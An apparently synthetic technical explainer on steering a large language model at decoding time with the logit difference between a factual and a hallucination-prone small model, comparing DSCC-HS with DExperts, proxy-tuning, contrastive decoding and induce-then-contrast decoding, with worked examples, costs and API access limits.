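# Steering a large language model with a factual and a hallucination-prone small model

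## Tokens, logits and factual errors in language models

A large language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question one small piece at a time, and the answer reads fluently whether or not it is true. One group of methods for reducing false answers leaves the large model (here the *target model*) unchanged and adjusts its output during writing, using two much smaller models. Training has pushed one, the *factual proxy*, towards true answers and the other, the *hallucination-prone proxy*, towards false but plausible ones. *DSCC-HS* (Zheng, 2025) proposed the most direct version. Several older, better-tested methods use the same arithmetic on the scores a language model gives to its possible next words.

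### Writing one token at a time

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the *tokeniser* cuts the text into *tokens* and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the *vocabulary*. A common word is often a single token, while a rarer one is split into pieces. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) show an example from Meta's Llama 2 models in which one candidate for the next token is the word fragment "extrem". Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) examined 23 model families in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* and found that current vocabularies are far larger than those of earlier designs, which had roughly 32,000 entries.

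Developers of different model families usually build different tokenisers. The same word may be one token for one model and three for another, and token number 5,000 may stand for different text in each model's vocabulary. These differences cause problems when someone adds the two models' scores together.

To write an answer, the model reads the question and the answer so far, then scores every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token based on these scores, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it reaches a special end marker or a length limit. The selection can be *greedy*, always taking the most probable token, or random, with more probable tokens drawn more often. Because each step builds on the tokens already chosen, an early mistake can lead to more mistakes later in the answer.

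### From logits to probabilities

The raw scores are called *logits*. As Kadav and colleagues describe it, the model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers *h*, and its last layer multiplies *h* by a matrix *W*. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so the result, *z* = *Wh*, contains one logit per token. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and the logits do not have to add up to a fixed total.

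The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Every result is positive, and the results sum to one. Suppose a model is asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The correct answer is Oasis. For simplicity, suppose the vocabulary holds only three tokens, each a band name. The logits in this table are invented.

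| Token | Logit | Probability | Logit after adding 5 to all | Probability | Logit after adding 5 to Oasis and Pulp only | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 2 | 66.5% | 7 | 66.5% | 2 | 1.3% |
| Oasis | 1 | 24.5% | 6 | 24.5% | 6 | 72.1% |
| Pulp | 0 | 9.0% | 5 | 9.0% | 5 | 26.5% |

Adding 5 to every logit leaves the token probabilities unchanged, because exp(z + 5) equals exp(z) × exp(5), and the factor exp(5) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, whatever the two values are. *AutoTool*, a 2025 paper on how AI agents choose tools, proves the converse as a lemma, showing that two lists of logits give the same probabilities *only if* they differ by a single constant.

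Three things follow that matter for steering. A logit has no natural zero, so a logit of 2 from one model and a logit of 2 from another are not comparable as they stand. Logarithms of probabilities will serve in place of logits, because, as *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) works out, they are just the logits minus a constant. And the constant is harmless only if every token receives it. The last two columns of the table show what happens otherwise: Blur falls from favourite to 1.3%, although the addition carried no information about which band is right. (A complication: some models squash their logits through a curved function before softmax. Kadav and colleagues had to correct for this in Gemma 4, since a constant added before the squashing no longer cancels.)

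Adding 2 to the logit of Oasis alone would raise its probability from 24.5% to about 71%. Steering depends on finding such targeted additions without knowing the answer in advance.

### Two kinds of plausible falsehood

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines *hallucinations* as plausible falsehoods, and the word has that meaning here. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025) also counts summaries that contradict their source document. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) excludes wrong answers given with expressed doubt. It also audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error.

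A model can produce a plausible falsehood because it lacks the fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Reweighting the candidate dates is unlikely to help unless it also introduces the correct date.

In other cases the model has the fact and still writes something else. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* A model may correctly complete a statement about where Oasis first played, yet fail to name the band when asked who first played at that club. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could reproduce it given the original passage leading up to it, and as recalled if the model could answer four differently worded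 questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, both leading models at the time, stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning first. This test of recall is strict, since one wrong answer out of four counts as a failure, but missing facts still cannot explain most of those failures.

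Small models store far fewer facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that the version with 1 billion parameters (the numbers, or *weights*, adjusted during training) failed to store 85% of the facts, against 23% for the version with 27 billion. The proxies in DSCC-HS also have about 1 billion parameters. If they resemble the small Gemma, they will seldom be able to supply a fact that the target model lacks.

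Kim and colleagues separated the two cases with a test that needs fewer resources. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked them again with different wording, altered instructions and different settings for picking tokens, without adding hints. If any variation produced the right answer, they treated the fact as accessible. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B answered correctly at least once for 62% of the errors, were confidently wrong every time for 36%, and never answered correctly but expressed doubt at least once for the remaining 2%. When one of the instructions invited the model to admit uncertainty, the confidently wrong share dropped to 4%, and most of the difference moved into the group with expressed doubt.

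Saying the model "has the fact" is generous for some of that 62%, because one correct answer across all the variations is enough, even if it was a lucky guess. The figure could also be too low, since another rephrasing might have worked on some of the questions the model got wrong every time.

The distinction does seem to predict which errors can be corrected. Kim and colleagues tested seven methods that use some estimate of the model's uncertainty. On average, these methods corrected about 30% of the errors they detected where the fact was accessible to the model, and about 4% where the model was confidently wrong every time. Methods that brought in outside information corrected about 20% in the second case. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Errors fell by up to 22% where the model had the fact and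 by less than 8% where it did not. Neither group tested steering with a pair of small models, so this evidence is indirect. But it fits Zheng's aim for DSCC-HS, which is to correct only the errors a model makes despite having the relevant knowledge.

### Retraining or steering

The usual way to change a model's behaviour is *fine-tuning*, which means training the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples to adjust its weights. Fine-tuning a large model takes a lot of memory, and each new version is as big as the original.

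*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), short for low-rank adaptation, greatly reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it. For an input x, the layer then computes W₀x + BAx. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and thin matrices of width 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the size of a stored fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

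Given that, why would anyone steer a model during writing (*at decoding time*, in the field's phrase) when they could fine-tune it? There are a few reasons, and they are not equally good:

- **The weights may be closed.** Nobody outside the company can fine-tune a model whose weights it keeps private, except on the company's terms. Liu and colleagues need only the model's scores over its vocabulary. This is still a real demand, because a service that returns nothing but finished text rules the method out.
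- **Training is expensive.** Tuning two small models costs far less than tuning a very large one, and the same pair can in principle steer several targets. LoRA narrows this advantage. Steering also has a running cost that LoRA avoids, since three models have to process the text at every token.
- **The change may have to be reversible.** An operator can turn steering down or off while the model is running. LoRA is reversible too, though, because subtracting BA restores the original weights.

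Closed weights seem to be the strongest of these. They do not apply to Zheng's experiment, because anyone can download and fine-tune its target model, Qwen3-8B.

### What the method takes for granted

At each token, the method subtracts the hallucination-prone proxy's logits from the factual proxy's logits and adds the result, the *steering offset*, to the target model's logits before softmax. For this to produce more truthful text, four things have to hold:

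- The difference between the two small models is mainly about factuality. Training can also make them differ in length, tone or willingness to hedge, and the subtraction passes those differences on as well.
- A difference learned by small models suits a larger one, which may go wrong on other questions and for other reasons.
- The vocabularies can be matched, so that each number in the offset reaches the token it belongs to.
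- The test scores measure truth. A score can also rise because the answers have come to resemble whatever the grader rewards.

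## How the difference between two small models changes the next token

At each token, software gives the same text, the question plus the answer so far, to the target model, the factual proxy and the hallucination-prone proxy. Assume for now that all three share a vocabulary (the models in DSCC-HS do not). Write z for the target's logits, z⁺ for the factual proxy's and z⁻ for the hallucination-prone proxy's, so that the steering offset is g = z⁺ − z⁻. Before adding g to z, the software multiplies it by a number α, the *steering strength*. The steered probabilities are

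p̃ = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) proposed this formula to make a model's text less toxic and control its sentiment. Zheng uses it without α, which is the same as setting α to 1.

The offset changes at each step because all three models take the answer so far as input. When the two proxies give nearly the same scores, every candidate token gets nearly the same offset, and softmax cancels it. This may happen at many steps. In their later work on proxy-tuning, which steers with a different pair of small models, Liu and colleagues counted how often steering changed Llama 2 13B's most probable token. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 often misleading questions, steering changed it at 18% of positions, most often near the start of an answer.

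### The same step as a product

Adding logits multiplies probabilities. For each token i, the formula is equivalent to

p̃(i) ∝ p(i) × (p⁺(i) / p⁻(i))^α

Here p, p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities from the target, the factual proxy and the hallucination-prone proxy. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the products must be divided by their total to sum to one. The two forms agree because exp(z + αg) equals exp(z) × (exp(z⁺) / exp(z⁻))^α, and each softmax has the same denominator for every token, so the denominators cancel in that division.

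The boost a token gets depends only on the ratio of the two proxies' probabilities, not on their size. A token that gets 50% from the factual proxy and 5% from the hallucination-prone one is boosted tenfold, and so is a token at 0.001% and 0.0001%. If both proxies give a false token a probability of 90%, the ratio is 1 and the pair does not directly lower that token's probability.

### A worked example

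This example reuses the question about the Boardwalk club, where Oasis is the true answer and Blur is the false one. The logits are invented, and α is 1.

| | Oasis (true) | Blur (false) | Pulp (other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's logit | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Target's probability | 25.9% | 70.5% | 3.5% |
| Factual proxy's logit | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Hallucination-prone proxy's logit | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Steering offset | +1.5 | −1 | 0 |
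| Steered logit | 5.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Steered probability | 79.8% | 17.8% | 2.4% |

The probability of Oasis rises from about 26% to 80%. Pulp's falls slightly even though its offset is zero, because the probabilities have to sum to one. If the software always takes the most probable token, it now writes Oasis. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, it will still write Blur more than one time in six.

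The factual proxy has the right answer in this table, but it does not need to. If its logits were 2, 2.5 and 1, and those of the hallucination-prone proxy were 0.5, 3.5 and 1, the factual proxy would answer Blur on its own. The offset would still be +1.5, −1 and 0, and the target model would still give Oasis a probability of 80%. The factual proxy only has to favor Oasis over Blur more than the hallucination-prone proxy does, by a large enough margin on this question. This matters because proxies with 1 billion parameters store few facts. Their limited knowledge is still a problem, though, because something in the two small models has to distinguish Oasis from Blur.

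### When the target model is too confident

If the target's logit for Blur is 9 instead of 5 and everything else stays the same, the target gives Blur 99.2% and Oasis 0.7%. With α = 1, the steered logits are 5.5 for Oasis and 8 for Blur, so Blur still gets 92% and steering doesn't correct the error. The offset raises Oasis by 1.5 and lowers Blur by 1, which closes only 2.5 of Blur's original lead of 5. At α = 2 the two tokens tie at a logit of 7, and at α = 3 Oasis reaches 92%.

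In general, a true token t overtakes a false token f when z_t + αg_t is greater than z_f + αg_f. Rearranged, the condition is

α(g_t − g_f) > z_f − z_t

The right side is the false token's lead over the true token in the target model, and the left side is how much steering reduces that lead. If g_t is larger than g_f, the smallest sufficient steering strength is the lead divided by g_t − g_f. This is 1 / 2.5 = 0.4 in the table and 5 / 2.5 = 2 in the harder case. The true token must meet this condition against every other token to become the most probable.

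Increasing α helps only when the difference between the small models favors the true token over the false one. If g_t is smaller than g_f, no positive α corrects the error, and a larger α makes it worse. A larger α can then also turn a correct answer into a false one, by the same inequality with the two tokens swapped.

With random sampling, there is no such threshold. Steering multiplies the odds of the true token against the false one by exp(α(g_t − g_f)), which is about 12 in both versions of the example. This makes the true token much more likely than the false one if the target model gave them similar probabilities, but the false token remains much more likely if the target gave it 99%.

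### Choosing the steering strength

Increasing α strengthens the steering but can make the text less fluent. In the DExperts experiments, Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and chose α = 2.0 for toxicity after comparing several values. Steering reduced the share of prompts that produced toxic text at least once in 25 attempts from 52% to 13%. Perplexity rose from 25 to 32. It measures how surprising the text is to another language model and is used here as a rough measure of fluency, with lower values being better. For sentiment, they used α = 3.2, because above about that value, each further loss of fluency came with a smaller change in sentiment.

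Steering towards truth can also make a model's answers less informative. In their proxy-tuning work, Liu and colleagues varied α from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA. The share of truthful answers kept rising with α, but the share of informative answers peaked at α = 0.4. They suggest that stronger steering made the model more likely to decline to answer. Someone who chose α by the truthfulness score alone would therefore pick the largest value and get a model that scores well partly because it declines to answer more often.

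A value of α means little without the pair of proxies it is used with. If further training doubled every entry in the offset, halving α would give exactly the same output. When α is left out, as in Zheng, the steering strength depends on how far apart training leaves the two proxies' logits, and the operator can't adjust it directly.

α can also be negative, which reverses the direction. In a small demonstration of rewriting, the DExperts sentiment models at α = −3.5 turned a sentence calling oat milk tasty and good for the environment into one calling it toxic and bad for the environment. By the same arithmetic, a pair built to suppress hallucination would promote it at a negative α.

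### How the offset differs from its relatives

The steering stage uses the DExperts formula at α = 1, though Zheng presents the difference between the two proxies as the stage's core innovation. Zheng's method differs from DExperts in how it trains the two small models and how it handles unequal vocabularies.

To compare the method with its other relatives, it helps to split the offset. Suppose both proxies began as the same small model, and call the logits of that untuned model z⁰. Then

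g = (z⁺ − z⁰) − (z⁻ − z⁰)

The first bracket is the change from factual tuning, and the second is the change from hallucination tuning. Because z⁰ cancels, the method doesn't require running the untuned model.

Proxy-tuning uses only the first bracket. If the untuned small model in the worked example had logits of 2, 2.5 and 1, proxy-tuning's offset would be +1 for Oasis, −0.5 for Blur and 0 for Pulp. This would close a gap of 1.5 between Oasis and Blur, instead of 2.5. Subtracting a model trained in the opposite direction, rather than the untuned one, adds the remaining 1.0.

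The second bracket also removes whatever the two trainings have in common. Suppose both sets of training examples contain only short answers, so that both proxies score the end marker 2 higher than the untuned model does. That 2 cancels in the difference between the two tuned proxies, but it stays in proxy-tuning's offset and makes the target's answers shorter. This is acceptable in proxy-tuning because Liu and colleagues want to transfer the whole effect of tuning, including format and style. The cancellation is useful for a method meant to change only factuality, provided the two sets of training examples are alike in everything else.

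DExperts offers some evidence that the added model matters, and that steering away from bad text doesn't have the same effect as steering towards good text. Liu and colleagues tuned the non-toxic expert on comments from the same source as the toxic anti-expert's to sharpen the contrast, although they did not think the expert could be free of bias. They also tested a version with only the anti-expert, using the target model in place of the expert. At the same strength of 2.0, this version produced toxic text for 19% of prompts, against 13% for the full method, and its perplexity was 52, against 32. When the task was to continue negative prompts positively, only 4% of its continuations were positive, against 36% for the full method, though that comparison is less clean because the full method ran at the higher strength of 3.2.

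*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the original method, which uses no tuned models. It scores each token by its log probability under a large model minus its log probability under a small one. The largest pair tested was OPT-13B and OPT-125M, which are from the same family but differ in size by a factor of about a hundred. Li and colleagues reasoned that small models are more prone to repetition and to drifting off topic, so subtracting a small model should remove these faults from the large one. In their example, the correct next token, "1961", had a probability of only 0.1 under the large model, but the contrast gave it a high score. The method can therefore bring out facts that only the larger model has learned. But the small model was not trained to produce falsehoods, so the contrast removes whatever small models do more of, whether or not it is false.

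| Method | Model it steers | Logits it adds | Logits it subtracts | α in main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSCC-HS | Qwen3-8B | 1B model tuned towards true answers | 1B model tuned towards false answers | 1 |
| DExperts | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 tuned on desirable text | GPT-2 tuned on undesirable text | 2.0 or 3.2 |
| Proxy-tuning | Llama 2 13B or 70B, untuned | Small tuned model | The same small model, untuned | 1 |
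| Contrastive decoding | OPT-13B | None | OPT-125M, untuned | 1 |

The rows overlap somewhat. Liu and colleagues point out that proxy-tuning can be regrouped as z⁺ + (z − z⁻), a small tuned model plus the difference between a large and a small untuned model. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) uses the same combination in product form and derives it from a theory of fine-tuning. Zheng's formula can be regrouped the same way, but this explains less because the target and the hallucination-prone proxy differ in size, family and tuning.

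The field uses its terms loosely. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, places DExperts under contrastive decoding and defines the whole group by softmax(z⁺ + α(z⁺ − z⁻)). This formula uses the expert as the model being steered, so it matches the anti-expert-only version of DExperts but not the version with three models.

### The plausibility cut-off

Since only the ratio of the proxies' probabilities counts, a token can get a huge boost even when every model gives it a tiny probability. In an example from Li and colleagues where the correct token was "1961", the large model gave "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small model gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. The first probability is roughly 40,000 times the second. On the logarithmic scale the difference was 10.6, the highest in the vocabulary.

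Their remedy is a *plausibility cut-off*. Before applying the contrast, they remove every token whose probability under the large model is below a fixed fraction of the most probable token's. With that fraction written β, token i survives only if

p(i) ≥ β × max p

They set β to 0.1. The rule may leave only one token when the large model is almost certain, so the contrast has no effect, but it keeps many tokens when the model is undecided. When Li and colleagues removed the rule for a pair of GPT-2 models, their MAUVE score, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text on a scale up to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

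Steering with a factual and a hallucination-prone proxy is probably less dangerous than that collapse suggests. Contrastive decoding subtracts everything the small model is good at, including spelling and grammar. In an example from Li and colleagues, the tokeniser splits "unicorn" in two. After "unic", the large and small models both give the ending a probability near 0.99, so the contrast is almost zero and bad continuations can score higher. When steering with two proxies, both give the ending about 0.99, so the ratio between them is close to 1 and the target model's own probability stays near 0.99.

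Junk tokens also start further behind. A token with a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ trails a favourite at 50% by about 19 on the logit scale. If its offset were 10.6 higher than the favourite's, it would still be behind at α = 1 and would take the lead at about α = 1.8. So Zheng's formula, which has no cut-off, is less likely to produce junk tokens than it would be at the strengths used in DExperts. Some risk remains because a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of unlikely tokens and random sampling can pick any of them.

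DExperts uses a slightly different cut-off. It keeps the smallest set of tokens that together hold 90% of the target's probability and removes the rest before adding the offset, so a removed token cannot return, however large the strength.

The cut-off that protects against nonsense also prevents factual steering from correcting the target's most confident errors. With β at 0.1, a token survives only if its logit is within 2.3 of the favourite's, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. Oasis survives in the first version of the worked example, where it trails Blur by 1, but is removed in the second, where it trails by 5. No α can then correct the error, although any value above 2 did so earlier. β would have to be below 0.007 for Oasis to remain a candidate. The DExperts rule also removes Oasis, since Blur alone holds more than 90% of the probability.

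Sometimes the desired token is very unlikely under the target model, and a strict cut-off could block it. For example, Liu and colleagues tuned a small model on arithmetic problems whose solutions end with four hash signs and the answer. Proxy-tuning, which has no cut-off, made the large models follow this format in more than 99.7% of their solutions, although they had never been trained on it.

Mitchell and colleagues start with a small tuned model's probabilities and reweight them by the ratio of a large untuned model's probabilities to a small untuned model's. As a compromise, they left the probabilities of tokens outside the tuned model's most probable set unchanged instead of setting them to zero. They describe the gains as mild, which overstates them. Factual errors per prompt fell from 0.300 to 0.289 when the set covered 95% of the probability, but rose to 0.352 at 90% and 0.348 at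 80%.

### What it costs to run

Generating each token requires all three models to run a *forward pass*, the full calculation from text to logits. Each model also needs a cache of intermediate results for the text so far, so that it doesn't have to process all of it again at every token. The models cannot share caches because their intermediate results differ. If LoRA produced both proxies from the same small model, they could share one copy of its weights but would still need separate caches.

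Zheng calls the overhead minimal. Parameter counts partly support this, since two 1-billion-parameter models add about a quarter to the arithmetic of an 8-billion-parameter model. Measured times in related work are less favourable.

Liu and colleagues timed proxy-tuning with two 7B proxies, running the three models one after another. Steering took about 2.4 times as long as running a directly tuned model of the target's size at 13B, and 1.5 times as long at 70B. A 512-token answer took 42 seconds instead of 16 at 13B, and 88 instead of 56 at 70B. Based on parameter counts alone, the factors would be about 2.1 and 1.2. In DExperts, adding two 124-million-parameter models to one of 774 million doubled the generation time, though it increased the parameter count by only about a third. Small models evidently take more time than their size suggests, at least when the models run in sequence. The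 GPT-2 models in DExperts are tiny by current standards, so the doubling may not carry over to DSCC-HS, but a slowdown of only a quarter would be surprising if its models run in sequence.

Running the models at the same time on separate processors removes most of the delay. A trial version of proxy-tuning was about as fast this way as a directly tuned model, but it used three graphics processors instead of one.

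*Speculative decoding* can also save time. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one forward pass, which is much quicker than generating them one by one. Mitchell and colleagues adapted this to a 70B Llama 2 model steered by a pair of 7B models. The small tuned model wrote the draft, and the two untuned models then processed it in one pass each, which gave the full steered probabilities at every position. When the steered choice differed from the draft, generation resumed from that point.

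Drafting eight tokens at a time raised the speed of steered decoding from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second on one set of questions and from 6.0 to 13.8 on another. Both speeds exceeded the 9.3 tokens per second of the unsteered 70B model writing one token at a time, though that model could use speculative decoding as well. Drafts of 16 tokens were slightly slower than drafts of eight. The output was identical to that of ordinary steered decoding.

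The gain from drafting depends on how often the draft matches the steered model's output. In Mitchell and colleagues' experiment, the small tuned model agreed closely with the steered model on most tokens. A factual proxy could draft for its target in the same way. Agreement may well be lower when a 1B Llama model drafts for an 8B Qwen model, because they come from different families and use different tokenisers.

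### Access to the target's logits

The formula needs a target logit for every token that might be chosen. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computers has all of these logits. A company that offers its model over the internet decides how many to reveal, usually as *log probabilities*, which work just as well in the formula.

Steering can work even when the user sees only part of the large model's list of token probabilities. When Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on a small version of GPT-3 in 2021, OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most probable tokens, so they applied the offset to those and ignored the rest. The share of prompts that led to toxic text fell from 52% to 11%, about as far as with full access to GPT-2. In effect, the provider limits which tokens can be chosen, and the user cannot adjust that limit.

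For the proxy-tuning work, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. Each request also started a new reply, so Liu and colleagues could not insert a steered token and have the model continue from it. They therefore tested only multiple-choice questions, which can be answered with one letter. The questions were about news from after GPT-3.5's training data ended. The expert was a Llama 2 7B model trained further on news articles retrieved for these questions, and the anti-expert was the same model without that training. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. The gain is statistically significant, and interesting because the expert scored only 37.2% on its own. But the articles were chosen to contain the answers, and a test of single-letter answers doesn't show how well the method steers a whole paragraph.

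OpenAI has since restricted access to token probabilities from its strongest models. As of late November 2026, its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless they set reasoning effort to "none". Reasoning effort controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support the "none" setting, so they return no token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do support it.

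Where OpenAI provides log probabilities, they cover only a short list of tokens. *Create a model response*, the reference page for OpenAI's main interface, describes a list of top tokens for each position, and users have reported successful requests for 20. In the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, one user got 20 from GPT-4.1 nano. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users met server errors when asking for two or more, but a later request for 20 succeeded on GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. The same request failed on GPT-5.4 mini.

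Twenty candidates would often include the true token when the target model gives several tokens similar probabilities, which is also when a modest offset can change which token is chosen. Steering a whole answer would still require an interface that lets the user continue from each chosen token, and probably one request per token. It would also require switching off the model's reasoning, which may lower accuracy more than steering raises it.

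Outside users can't apply the full steering method to OpenAI's two strongest models in that guide, because the models' scores are closed as well as their weights. For these users and models, that defeats what looked like the best argument for steering over fine-tuning, which was that the weights are closed. OpenAI could still steer its models, as could any other company that runs its own. Outsiders can apply the full method to models with open weights, but they can also fine-tune those models.

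## Training one model to be factual and another to hallucinate

Because the steering offset passes on every difference between the two proxies, their training answers should ideally differ only in whether they are true. In practice, the false answers may also be longer or come from a different writer.

### What the two sets of answers should share

In an ideal training pair, the true and false answers differ only in the wrong fact. *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations* (Zhang, Cui et al., 2025) gives the example of a linguistics conference, which the true sentence places in Bangkok and the false one in Singapore. If one small model were trained on the true answers from many such pairs and another on the false ones, both would learn to write short, plain statements, and this shared style would cancel out. In the conference example, the models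 would disagree only at the name of the city.

Users will ask about things other than the city in the example, so the hallucination-prone proxy has to learn a tendency that carries over to new questions. It should favour answers that sound right but are wrong, ideally the same wrong answers that the target is likely to give, because subtracting errors that the target would never make achieves very little. The factual proxy only has to avoid picking up this tendency, but training on true answers can also go wrong.

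In real training pairs, the true and false answers can differ in length as well as accuracy. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examines 15,443 pairs of true and false answers to questions about financial filings. Both answers in a pair respond to the same question about the same source text, so they match in topic, but the false answers average 76.5 words and the true ones 35.0. The shortest false answer has 28 words, while some true answers have only one.

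Suppose someone trained two proxies on these pairs. At the end of a sentence, about 35 words in, the factual proxy might give the end marker a probability of 10% and the hallucination-prone proxy 1%. If the relative probabilities of all other tokens are the same in both proxies, steering at α = 1 multiplies the odds of stopping by 11. A target that would have stopped there 5% of the time now stops 37% of the time. (The probabilities are invented.) The target's answers become shorter, even though the proxies don't differ on any fact.

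Shorter answers can also look more factual. As a control, *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) trained Mistral 7B, an open model, on biographies the model had written, with claims deleted at random regardless of whether they were true. The share of the model's claims that Wikipedia supported rose from 29.6% to 53.4%, while the number of claims per biography fell from 63 to about 12. The model also began to decline more than a quarter of the requests, so brevity may not explain the whole rise.

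The same problem may affect the methods below. All of them use HaluEval, a collection of 30,000 false texts that ChatGPT produced by altering material from existing datasets. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple rules based on answer length could match or beat elaborate hallucination detectors on three other question datasets, so length can be closely tied to whether an answer is true. Because ChatGPT wrote only the false versions, a pair of models trained on HaluEval could also learn to tell ChatGPT's style from that of the original datasets.

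### Subtracting a model trained on falsehoods

Zhang and colleagues introduced *induce-then-contrast decoding* (ICD), the first version of which dates from December 2023. ICD trains only a hallucination-prone model and uses the target model in place of the factual proxy.

For question answering, Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 false question-and-answer pairs from HaluEval. For biography writing, they collected 3,500 true biographies from Wikipedia and had ChatGPT change the facts in each, such as dates, occupations and places, while keeping the person the same. They then used LoRA to train the base version of Llama 2 7B on the false texts, with the usual objective of raising the probability of each next token in the example.

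With p for the target's probabilities and p⁻ for those of the hallucination-prone model, ICD scores each token i by

s(i) = k log p(i) − log p⁻(i)

and applies softmax to the scores. At k = 2 this is log p + (log p − log p⁻), which is the steering formula at α = 1 with the target as its own factual proxy. Zhang and colleagues used k = 2 and a plausibility cut-off for biographies. For TruthfulQA they used k = 1 and no cut-off, which leaves only the ratio of the two models' probabilities. That would be risky for writing text, but their version of TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice test in which the model writes nothing. The software scores answers that the test supplies. *MC1* is the percentage of questions on which the best true answer outscores every false one, and *MC2* is the share of probability that falls on the true answers.

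The target in the following tests is Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta trained further to follow instructions and behave well in conversation.

| Model whose scores ICD subtracts | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (unsteered target) | 37.62 | 54.60 |
| The target itself, prompted to give false answers | 37.87 | 57.77 |
| Llama 2 7B base, with no false training | 41.79 | 60.44 |
| 1.3B model tuned on false answers | 43.01 | 65.57 |
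| Llama 2 7B base tuned on false answers | 46.32 | 69.08 |

Subtracting the plain base model's predictions raised the MC1 score by 4.17 points without any false training data. This was nearly half of the best gain, 8.70 points, which came from subtracting the predictions of a model tuned on false data. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain from the base model to its lack of the honesty that chat training aims for. ICD therefore partly exploits the difference between a chat model and a base model, which includes everything else that chat training changes.

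The 1.3B model is the closest example here of a small hallucination-prone proxy steering a larger target. The result is encouraging, but its MC1 is only 1.22 points above that of the untuned 7B base, or ten questions out of 817. Zhang and colleagues did not subtract an untuned 1.3B model, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the false answers contributed at that size.

Steering with the 7B model tuned on false answers also raised MC1 for larger targets, from 37.75 to 48.47 for Llama 2 13B Chat and from 37.70 to 51.04 for the 70B version. The size difference alone can't explain these gains, because subtracting the ordinary 7B chat model from the 70B one lowered MC1 to 33.66.

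The amount of false data mattered a good deal. With 1,000 false pairs instead of 10,000, MC1 reached only 39.12, which is worse than subtracting the base model with no false training. Perhaps a little tuning makes the base model answer more like a chat model before making it reliably wrong, which shrinks the useful difference. Zhang and colleagues also had people pick out 294 real errors from the target model's answers. Training on those gave 39.22, about the same as 1,000 synthetic errors. Real errors may help more per example, though both results are low.

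The type of text mattered less. False summaries gave an MC1 of 45.22 and false dialogue 46.20, close to the 46.32 from false answers to questions. This is good evidence that the model learned a general tendency to be wrong, not just 10,000 particular falsehoods. MC2 varied more, at 63.67 for summaries and 69.08 for questions and answers.

The gain was smaller on biographies. FActScore splits a biography into single claims and reports the percentage that Wikipedia supports. ICD raised the score from 63.8 to 66.3 on prompts about 500 people. The gain is unlikely to come from brevity, because the model answered about as often and made about as many claims as before. GPT-4 compared 80 pairs of biographies for factuality and preferred the steered one 32 times and the ordinary one 17 times, with 31 ties. Scores on two general tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by less than one point.

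In a biography of the Soviet commander Vasily Chuikov, steering corrected the birth year from 1904 to 1900. Reversing the subtraction produced a fluent account of his boyhood in an invented village, where friends called him "Professor".

### Inducing errors with true sentences

A model trained on a fixed set of false answers may learn only the kinds of error in that set. In *DHI* (diverse hallucination induction), Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to induce more varied errors from true text. They took correct answers from HaluEval, had GPT-4o expand each into a full sentence, and recorded which tokens held the answer. This gave 9,196 training examples.

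Ordinary training minimises the sum of −log P(y) over all tokens y in the text. DHI changes the sum for the set N of answer tokens:

L = −Σ log P(yₜ) + (1 − w) Σ_{t in N} log P(yₜ)

Together, the two terms give each answer token a weight of w and every other token a weight of 1. At w = 0.05, the best setting, the model learns mostly how to phrase the sentence and very little about what the answer is. Guo and colleagues also stop later tokens from using the answer tokens during training, so that the altered training disrupts the rest of the sentence less.

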